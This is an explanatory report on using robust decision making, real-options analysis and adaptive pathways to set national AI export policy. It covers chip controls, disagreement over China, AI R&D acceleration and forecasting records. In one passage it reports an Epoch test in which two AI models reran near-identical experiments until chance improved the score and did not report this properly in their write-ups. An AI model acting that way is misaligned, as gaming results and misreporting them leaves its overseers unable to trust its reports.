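# Robust decision-making and real-options methods applied to national AI strategy

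## What choice does a government face, and why is the uncertainty called deep?

Robust decision making, real-options analysis and adaptive policy pathways are methods for choosing a course of action when nobody can confidently predict its results. They grew out of long-term policy research, corporate finance and climate adaptation. Governments that lead in artificial intelligence (AI) now face such a choice in deciding how much of the technology to export, to whom and on what terms. Some of these decisions are hard to undo, and the best course depends on how fast AI will advance and how quickly rivals will catch up.

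Most of the debate concerns the United States, because American firms such as Nvidia design many of the chips that AI runs on. Developers use these chips to train a model and then to run it for users (inference). Training produces the model's weights, a large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the best chips using machines that print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced of these machines. American officials can therefore restrict chips, chipmaking equipment, weights, or the help that US citizens give to foreign factories. They can apply the restrictions to China alone or to most of the world.

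### Control, diffusion and leverage

Winter-Levy (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, drew on dozens of interviews to sort American opinion into three strategies.

Advocates of control want to keep the most advanced chips, large computing clusters and model weights within a small group of allies: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps a few other democracies. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates would be excluded. Supporters include national-security officials and analysts who expect AI to become far more powerful within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the strategy in a June 2024 memo. On this view, a data centre in the Gulf is a strategic asset under a foreign government's control, and that government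 could steal the weights or, if a breakthrough looked close, seize the building. Some people who worry about AI safety support the same policy for a different reason. They fear that exporting large clusters would add a third and a fourth competitor to the race between the United States and China, leaving everyone less room for careful testing.

Advocates of diffusion want American technology to become the world's default as fast as possible. Much of their support comes from businesses, including Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the chipmakers, but some comes from analysts who expect AI to spread gradually. They argue that customers whom the United States turns away will buy elsewhere or build their own. Saudi Arabia, which faced limits on buying advanced American chips, put $400 million into the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Whoever builds a country's cloud services first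 also tends to keep the business, because changing supplier is expensive. Advocates also cite American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow, and Britain's attempt to hoard textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution. In both cases the damage to the exporter built up over years or decades, so they are most relevant to AI if AI moves at a similar pace.

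Leverage means trading access to American chips for concessions, country by country. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would ask buyers mainly for safety measures: reports of AI incidents, strong protection for model weights, and identity checks on the customers of new data centres. Foreign-policy officials looking for influence might ask for a break with the Chinese firm Huawei, military basing rights or votes at the United Nations. Winter-Levy sees two practical difficulties. Negotiators must judge correctly how badly the buyer wants the chips, because asking too little gives away a strategic technology and asking too much sends the buyer to China. Bargaining also takes time. Microsoft complained repeatedly about its wait for licences to supply G42, an Emirati partner, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment.

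These are stylised positions, and real proposals mix them, so two broader labels are useful for comparison. A frontier-first strategy, of which control is the purest form, prioritises holding the most capable AI and denying it to rivals over spreading it. An adoption-first strategy, such as diffusion, prioritises worldwide use of the country's AI over holding the most capable systems. Staged exports fall between the two, with a government releasing them in steps on terms that let it stop or reverse them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, proposed another compromise to senators in December 2026. According to IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first, let older compete* (2026), he wants Americans to get each new generation of chips first while Nvidia sells older generations around the world.

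### Why the answer turns on timing

Winter-Levy found that the control and diffusion camps often differ in what they assume about when and how abruptly transformative AI (AI that changes economies and military power on a large scale) will arrive. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025), Mikołaj Barczentewicz's brief for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), centers on this question and sets out two scenarios for chip sales to China.

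In the first scenario, transformative AI arrives within two or three years of the brief, in 2027 or 2028. Chinese laboratories may well match or copy the leading models by then. But chip controls would still limit China in time, because a country short of chips can run fewer copies of a model, for fewer users and fewer military tasks. The chip analyst Dylan Patel points out that training a model achieves almost nothing until somebody deploys it at scale. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said that the firm's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money.

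If transformative AI is ten or more years off, Chinese manufacturers have time to build their own industry. The controls would cost American firms revenue and give Chinese suppliers a reason to replace them and a home market to sell to. Patel expects China to win in the long run because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term".

The record up to early 2025 supports both halves of the argument. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre-class chips by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier, without ASML's best machines. Yet the controls held its output of these chips to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia's H800, a chip with capabilities reduced to comply with American rules. Its engineers got round the slow links between chips by using 20 of the 132 processing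 units on each one to manage communication. The controls seem to have limited volume more than know-how. Volume is what matters if AI is close, but know-how probably matters more over ten years.

Two scenarios are too few, however. ICLE's brief opens with two unknowns, the speed of AI and the state of China's chip industry when AI arrives, and these can vary independently. Even if transformative AI takes a decade, Chinese firms might still be unable to build the most advanced chipmaking machines, in which case controls on those machines would have remained effective throughout. The technology writer Ben Thompson thinks it reasonable to assume that SMIC will stall without a Chinese supplier of such machines, so he would allow sales of finished chips while tightening controls on equipment. His proposal doesn't clearly fit anywhere on a single scale from open to closed.

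### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Davis (2012), reviewing two decades of national-security planning at RAND, uses "risk" in its everyday sense of the potential for something bad to happen. The size of a risk depends on how likely the event is and how much harm it would do. The economist Frank Knight used the word more narrowly in 1921, for cases that known probabilities describe well, and called the rest "uncertainty". Davis calls ordinary uncertainty "normal". A poker player faces this kind, not knowing the next card but knowing the deck, the odds and what winning is worth. Standard tools are enough here, and an analyst can work out the probabilities or vary one assumption at a time to see whether the answer changes.

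Those tools become unreliable under deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, took the phrase from a 2001 talk on climate change by the economist Kenneth Arrow and supplied their own definition. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that links actions to results, the probabilities to put into that model, or the value of the outcomes. They studied policy with effects 30 or more years away and tested their methods on sustainable development over the twenty-first century. Export decisions have a shorter horizon, but the definition sets no minimum, and the uncertainty about chip sales to China meets all three of its conditions.

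Take the model first. *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press story that AsiaOne carried, sets Huang against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Huang holds that a ban pushes China to build up its own industry, while sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. Amodei holds that China will build that industry whatever the United States does, and that selling it chips gives it a large boost during the many years the work will take. They disagree about cause and effect, and better odds on the arrival of AI would not settle the matter. Nor does the one recent piece of evidence. In August 2026 Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of its H200 chip, which US officials had licensed for sale. That fits Amodei's view that China has no intention of becoming dependent. It also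 came after years of American restrictions, so Huang could call it a result of them. (Huang has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, and Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers.)

Views on the probabilities differ widely. Amodei suggested in early 2025 that extremely powerful AI could appear by 2026 or 2027. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who discounts such dates because the executives who give them have their own incentives, put it at around 2030 or a little later. The scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom supporters of diffusion like to cite, discuss the pace of change rather than a date. They argue that general-purpose technologies have shifted the balance of power between states slowly and indirectly, as whole economies learned to use them.

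People also want different things from the policy. In 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, reversed the ban in July, and began issuing licences in August after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue. In *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, could not tell whether the aim was to gain leverage in trade talks, raise money for the government or secure a lasting technological lead. An analyst cannot rank the options without knowing which of these aims counts as success, however good the forecast.

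The words "or cannot agree" account for much of the definition's importance, though Davis leaves them out and refers only to what "we" do not know with confidence. A cabinet whose members are each certain of different things has no shared forecast to act on, just like a cabinet whose members are all unsure. When the administration tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026, it was divided over how to regulate such sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). In that situation, the usual procedure, in which analysts agree on a best estimate and then pick the policy that suits it, tends to go wrong in one of two ways. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call these gridlock, where the parties argue over projections and never get to solutions, and overconfidence,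 where they settle on a plan that fails once the future departs from the estimate.

### The basic terms and the three methods

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Takeoff speed is separate from the arrival date that divides the two ICLE scenarios, since AI could arrive late and still take off fast. Speed matters to a government because every policy change has a lead time between the decision and its effect, and a fast takeoff might be over before a new export rule had any effect.

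An effect is irreversible if a later government cannot undo it without excessive expense or harm. Barczentewicz gives the example of export controls on chips. China's reliance on Taiwanese chips gives it a reason not to start a war that would wreck the factories. Controls weaken that reason immediately, because Chinese firms that cannot buy from TSMC lose less if it stops producing. They may also weaken it permanently, because Chinese manufacturers that have learned to make equally advanced chips will not need to depend on Taiwan again when the controls end. Exports can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a foreign government has copied them. So neither selling nor refusing to sell is a safe way to wait for more information.

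Regret measures how far a strategy falls short, in a given future, of the best strategy for that future. Lempert and colleagues write it as a subtraction:

regret of strategy *s* in future *f* = (best result that any available strategy achieves in *f*) − (result of *s* in *f*)

Suppose a chip ban would be worth 10 to the exporter if AI arrives soon, and open sales would be worth 4 (both numbers are invented). In that future, open sales have a regret of 6 (10 minus 4) and the ban has none. If AI arrives late, the figures might be reversed.

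A signpost is something observable that officials track to learn which future is developing, and a trigger is the value at which they begin a prepared change of policy. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California, examined plans with RAND under which it would compare projected supply with projected demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap had passed a preset threshold. For chip controls, China's monthly output of advanced wafers could serve as a signpost, with an agreed number as the trigger.

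The three methods address different questions. Analysts use robust decision making (RDM) to find the strategy that fails least badly. They run the candidates through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for one whose regret stays small in most of them. Real-options analysis estimates the value of waiting. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take, delay, expand or abandon an action later, and its option value is what it is worth to keep that choice open until more is known. Planners use adaptive policy pathways to decide when to switch policies. They map sequences of policies in advance, together with the conditions for moving from one to the next. Barczentewicz recommends something close to these methods, urging the US government to keep its controls flexible, state its forecasts openly and set clear metrics for checking them. But the brief names no metric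 or threshold, and neither Barczentewicz nor Winter-Levy calculates how any of the strategies would fare.

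## Why not forecast the speed of AI progress and plan for the likeliest case?

The obvious alternative to all three methods is to choose the export policy that suits good forecasters' central estimate of how fast AI will advance. One difficulty is that this requires forecasting four separate things: when AI will be able to do most AI research, how much progress will speed up once it can, whether the faster progress will continue or stall, and how long rivals will need to copy the results. A frontier-first strategy looks best if automation comes soon, the speed-up is large and lasting, and copying is slow. If progress stalls, followers eventually catch up however slowly they copy.

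A forecaster with decent information on each question can still know very little about the combination. Suppose the forecaster gives 60 percent to the likelier answer on each of the four questions and treats the questions as independent. The probability that all four likelier answers are correct is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent. That is still the likeliest single combination, but a plan built for it will be built for the wrong future about seven times in eight. The real unknowns are linked (for instance, a large speed-up would probably make a lead harder to close), so the true probability could be a good deal higher, but the likeliest combination can still be quite unlikely.

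### How much AI research AI already does

In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes two stages, AI R&D automation and recursive self-improvement. The first is already under way, as AI companies delegate a growing share of research work to AI systems. The second is the end point, where the systems build their successors with no human intervention.

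The companies' own figures show the delegation growing quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work through many steps on their own) had worked fewer total hours than its human researchers. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human one, and by October 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates are more informative than hours, which measure only activity. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take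 a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work of four to eight hours. Some of the gain may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success also varies a lot by type of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the harder coding tasks for inference.

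Anthropic uses a different measure from the one behind OpenAI's 46 percent. It estimates that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The company weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

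Neither figure measures research judgement, which still comes mostly from people. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output of OpenAI's agents up to August. In company interviews, OpenAI staff complained of agents' poor judgement and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

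Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this part of the job by giving Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asking them to invent a better way of refining a trained model (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 percent after a correction for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up reported this properly. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of the human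 method's result.

This was one task and one rival method, so it is weak evidence about research in general. It also doesn't contradict the companies' figures, because agents can save researchers a lot of time long before they can replace them. Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast and think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence that AI can produce new ideas as well as execute old ones. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar award, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On October 6 OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, many of them in a formal language that lets a computer check each step. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts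 because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find such errors quickly because a proof is either valid or not. A proposal for training a better model may need weeks of expensive computing to test, which is one reason to be careful about assuming that AI will do as well at AI research as it has at mathematics.

### How much faster progress has become

The best outside estimate comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the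 analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. There was also no comparison group of researchers working without AI.

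What the doubling implies depends on how one models research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of the computing power that goes into training and the efficiency that better algorithms add. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, allows for a range of two to three times.

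Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product. With experimental computing power unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. If better models raise this factor further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year, which would be a fast takeoff.

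AI would speed up research much less under a different assumption. In Cotra's model, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of something else. But if half of a researcher's time goes on work that AI cannot speed up and nothing can replace, even infinitely fast help with the other half will only double the researcher's output, and better coding agents will soon add almost nothing. A government could not work out which assumption to use by estimating the 1.9 figure more precisely.

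### Will progress stall, and can rivals keep up?

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It thinks computing power may matter more over time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. AISI commits to neither view and sees reasons why progress could slow as well as speed up.

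A rough guide to the copying lag is the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model scores about as well as the top closed ones did six or seven months earlier. This gap probably understates the leaders' advantage, since it excludes the stronger models that companies have not released. It also does not measure how many copies of a model a rival can afford to run.

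If the leader's pace of AI progress doubles, a six-month lag contains as much progress as a full year used to, so a rival that stays the same number of months behind faces a wider gap in ability. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes an extreme case: if advanced AI keeps requiring enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and can also improve itself rapidly, middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states will never catch up.

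All of this concerns what the models can do, but a government cares about their effects on economies and armies. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) accepts that advanced AI is a transformative technology but argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. The essay, which announces a new research organisation, states this as one of its theses and offers no new measurements. The economic record supports this view so far, as AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. If the thesis is right, a lead of several months at the frontier gives a country less power than it seems to, and the case for an adoption-first strategy is stronger. But national averages are a poor guide to narrower uses such as cyberattack, where a small team could use a new model without waiting for anyone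 else to reorganise.

### How recent forecasts have fared

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. It reports that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Events they had predicted within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

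| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
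| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 (formal validation pending) |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

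Todd was more bullish than most, but he put the chance of the mathematical breakthrough happening by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd's account of his errors is useful for a planner. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last or whether progress would fall back to its older, slower trend. Todd often settled on a number halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. Cotra did something similar in January 2026, when forecasting the length of software task that AI could complete half the time. The old trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a faster one by raising the median to 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that the answer would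 be below 40. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called these figures much too conservative by early March, after one new model had raised the record from about five hours to about 12. (The measurement was itself very uncertain, with a confidence interval running from 5.3 to 66 hours.)

The table's seven rows are also weaker evidence than they look. The faster trend caused most of the misses, so they are closer to one surprise than to six independent ones. Todd chose the questions and graded his own forecasts along with other people's, though the result doesn't make him look good. The last row also shows that people can underestimate the technology without underestimating its economic effects.

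Forecasters disagree even about how fast AI is progressing now. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Mowshowitz interprets METR's estimate as several months ahead of that scenario. Both may be right, since Todd's figure covers overall progress and Mowshowitz is discussing the acceleration of research. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

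Most current forecasts expect research to be automated soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's own data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's record suggests assuming that things will take one to three times as long as company leaders say. If a planner applied that rule to OpenAI's target, counting from September 2026, the date could fall anywhere from March 2028 to March 2031. The rule is based on six-month predictions, so this use goes well beyond its evidence, and the resulting range still spans three years, most of a presidential term.

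### Should a government state a probability at all?

Specialists in deep uncertainty think it is a mistake to ask for a better forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that policy analysts usually present expert knowledge to governments as predictions, which under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Lempert recommends that analysts use many models side by side, keep learning, and work out robust solutions with decision-makers.

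Applied to AI, the argument depends on the difference between parameters and models. Two experts who disagree about whether Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of 1.4 or 1.9 disagree about a parameter, and more data should narrow the gap. Cotra and Kapoor's group disagree about the model, because they differ about what a faster pace leads to. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is so hard to find because the two sides have different worldviews. If one camp expects upheaval within two years and the other expects gradual change over decades, their average is a date in the 2030s that neither camp believes in.

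The invented payoffs from the discussion of regret show what this does to a decision. If AI arrives soon, a chip ban is worth 10 to the exporter and open sales are worth 4. If it arrives late, open sales are worth 10. The value of a ban in the late case is where the models come in. Someone who agrees with Huang that a ban pushes China into building a rival industry might put it at 4. Someone who agrees with Amodei that China will build the industry anyway might put it at 9. Write *p* for the probability that AI arrives soon. The ban has the higher expected value when

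10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 4*p* + 10(1 − *p*), so *p* > 50 percent, on Huang's view;

10*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 4*p* + 10(1 − *p*), so *p* > 14 percent, on Amodei's.

Even if every forecaster in the country agreed on 30 percent, one minister would have reason to choose open sales and the other a ban.

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in, reply that the government will act in some way whatever its theory of uncertainty. A minister who accepts Huang's payoffs and bans the chips is acting as if the chance of early AI were above 50 percent. The classic version of this argument is the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 proof that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency behaves as if maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. On this view, a minister who declines to state the odds still acts on them, but colleagues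 can't criticise those odds and nobody can check them afterwards against what happened. Todd could find out who had been wrong, and in which direction, only because people had written their numbers down.

Bayesians can also handle rival models by giving each a probability. With *p* at 30 percent, open sales are worth 8.2. The ban is worth 5.8 on Huang's view and 9.3 on Amodei's, so it has the higher expected value if the minister is at least 69 percent confident in Amodei's view.

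However, that calculation shows that the timing forecast could not settle the matter. The answer now depends on a 69 percent threshold for a question on which no forecaster has a track record. China's restrictions on the H200 were consistent with both views, so even good evidence may not change the estimate much. Savage's theorem also describes a single chooser with consistent preferences, which a divided cabinet is not, and it gives no guidance on whose probabilities the cabinet should adopt.

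Methods that avoid probabilities also have limits. Minimax regret, for instance, favours the policy whose largest regret is smallest, but analysts still have to decide which futures to include, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If they then weigh every included future alike, they ignore evidence about which ones are more likely. A good method would take such evidence into account. METR's finding, for example, should make any government take a fast takeoff more seriously than it did in 2024.

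After these concessions, the two sides differ mainly over the order of work. A Bayesian first settles the probabilities and then derives the policy from them, while a practitioner of robust methods starts with the policies and works out which beliefs would favour each. The thresholds of 50 and 14 percent are results of the robust approach. A minister may well find it easier to judge whether the chance of early AI is above 14 percent than to estimate the chance itself.

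### What a run of underestimates should change

Nearly all of Todd's misses on capabilities were in the same direction, which is a reason to shift the central estimate earlier. Many were also very large, which is a reason to widen the range around it. Making only one of these changes would leave either a central estimate that has repeatedly been wrong or a range that is too narrow. There is no formula for how far to shift, particularly if the misses amount to one surprise, and a forecaster could shift too far. The one forecast on which Todd may have been too optimistic was a median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

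Raising the cabinet's estimate of early AI from 30 to 45 percent would not settle the policy, because the ban would still be better on Amodei's payoffs and open sales would still be better on Huang's. Both sets of payoffs would favor the same policy only if the estimate rose above 50 percent. Below that, the cabinet has just as much reason at 45 percent as at 30 to look for a policy that does tolerably well on both views.

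Robust methods are also vulnerable to forecasting errors, because somebody has to choose which futures to simulate. Even if an analyst had asked AI researchers in December 2024 how long AI would take to solve a great open problem in mathematics, and had halved their median answer to get the fastest case, the simulations would have included no solution before about 2039.

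## How does robust decision making compare strategies without agreed probabilities?

Analysts who use robust decision making (RDM) leave probabilities until the end, when they know which assumptions matter to the decision. The method grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about combat simulations. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Britain sent a task force on a voyage of about two months. While the ships were still at sea, colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to provide insight rather than predictions. RDM's developers later decided that the challenge had been the wrong one. A model that cannot predict how a war will go may still help a commander decide which forces to bring, provided that analysts run it many times and study all the results together.

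### Setting up the problem

An RDM study starts with four lists, abbreviated as XLRM. X stands for the uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, L for the policy levers, R for the relationships that connect actions to results, and M for the measures of success. Decision-makers and analysts draw up the lists together.

For AI exports, the uncertainties might include the length of takeoff, the time rivals need to copy a leading model and the output of Chinese chip factories. The levers could be chip licences, limits on chipmaking equipment and security conditions for model weights. The measure of success might be the size of the American lead, the share of the world's AI that runs on American technology, or export revenue. The relationships are usually equations in a computer model, and Huang and Amodei disagree about them. Analysts can write a version for each view and run every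 strategy under both, without deciding who is right.

The rest of the analysis depends on these lists, yet practitioners have little help drawing them up. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) reviews the main methods for deep uncertainty, including RDM, and concludes that they specify which components an analysis needs but offer little guidance on how to produce them efficiently.

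The analysts then set a plausible range for each uncertainty. A future consists of one value for each uncertainty. Testing every combination is rarely possible, because ten values for each of seven uncertainties would give ten million futures. A common solution is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equal slices and samples each slice exactly once. Molina-Perez used it in a 2016 study of international support for clean energy, which combined 300 sampled sets of seven technological factors with 12 climate scenarios to give 3,600 futures.

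Historical data can narrow the range of futures, but often not by much. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, illustrates RDM with an early study of carbon taxes and subsidies for low-carbon technology. Its model had 30 uncertain inputs. The analysts accepted only combinations that reproduced the previous 50 years of economic growth and energy technologies' market shares, then searched for the most varied set they could find, which contained 1,611 futures. All of them matched the past, but their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

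The computer runs each strategy in each future and stores the results. The climate study tested four strategies (taxes alone, subsidies alone, both, or no action) and produced 6,444 results. Subsidies alone and no action did consistently worse than the other two, so the analysts could drop them without anyone having to agree on a forecast.

### Regret, with numbers

Analysts often compare the remaining strategies by their regret, which is how far each falls short of the best available strategy in a given future. The table below illustrates this with invented payoffs on a single scale of national benefit, with regrets in brackets. It covers three export strategies and four futures, which differ in whether takeoff is fast or slow and whether the leading models are hard or easy for rivals to copy.

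| Strategy | Fast, hard to copy | Fast, easy to copy | Slow, hard to copy | Slow, easy to copy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 90 (0) | 40 (10) | 50 (20) | 20 (70) | 70 |
| Export widely | 20 (70) | 50 (0) | 70 (0) | 90 (0) | 70 |
| Staged exports | 70 (20) | 50 (0) | 65 (5) | 75 (15) | 20 |

Restriction is most useful if takeoff is fast and copying is hard. If takeoff is slow and copying is easy, the exporter gives up its markets to protect a lead that soon disappears. Staged exports tie with wide exports for best in one of the four futures and are not the best strategy in the other three. But their largest regret is 20, compared with 70 for each alternative, so the minimax regret rule selects them.

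Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities, and these do not all lead to the same choice. The table below applies five of them to the same payoffs.

| Rule | Restrict | Export widely | Staged exports | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case payoff | 20 | 20 | 50 | Staged |
| Smallest largest regret | 70 | 70 | 20 | Staged |
| Highest average, all futures weighted equally | 50 | 57.5 | 65 | Staged |
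| Regret of 20 or less in the most futures | 3 | 3 | 4 | Staged |
| Regret of 10 or less in the most futures | 2 | 3 | 2 | Export widely |

RDM analysts commonly use a rule like those in the bottom two rows, which favor strategies with acceptable results in many futures and give little weight to the worst case. But analysts have to decide what counts as acceptable, and here lowering the limit from 20 to 10 changes which strategy ranks first. Wide exports rank first under the stricter limit even though they are a disaster in the fast, hard-to-copy future. No rule is best in all circumstances, so practitioners treat the choice of rule as something for the decision-makers to discuss when they set up the problem.

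Probabilities come in at the end, as thresholds. Take only the two most different futures, and let *p* be the probability of the fast, hard-to-copy one and 1 − *p* the probability of the slow, easy-to-copy one. The expected payoffs are

restrict: 90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 70*p*

export widely: 20*p* + 90(1 − *p*) = 90 − 70*p*

staged exports: 70*p* + 75(1 − *p*) = 75 − 5*p*

Staged exports beat wide exports when *p* is above 15/65, or about 0.23, and beat restriction when *p* is below 55/75, or about 0.73. A minister who puts the chance at 30 percent and one who puts it at 70 percent could therefore both accept staged exports, for different reasons. The main practical attraction of RDM is that they could agree on a policy without settling their disagreement about the future.

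### Finding the conditions under which a strategy fails

It is easy to see where a strategy does badly across four futures, but analysts need scenario discovery when there are several thousand. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines the method as identifying the combinations of model inputs for which a proposed strategy does worse than the alternatives.

The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It treats each simulated future as a point in a space with one dimension for each uncertainty, and analysts mark the points where the strategy failed. PRIM starts with a box around all the points and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, often about 5 percent of the points. Each time, it chooses the slice whose removal most raises the proportion of failures inside the box.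 The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor early cut does little harm.

This produces a series of smaller and smaller boxes, and a person has to choose among them. Coverage is the share of all failures that a box contains. Density is the share of the futures inside the box that are failures. Smaller boxes usually have higher density but lower coverage. Analysts also want a box with few conditions, because a scenario with nine conditions is of little use to a minister.

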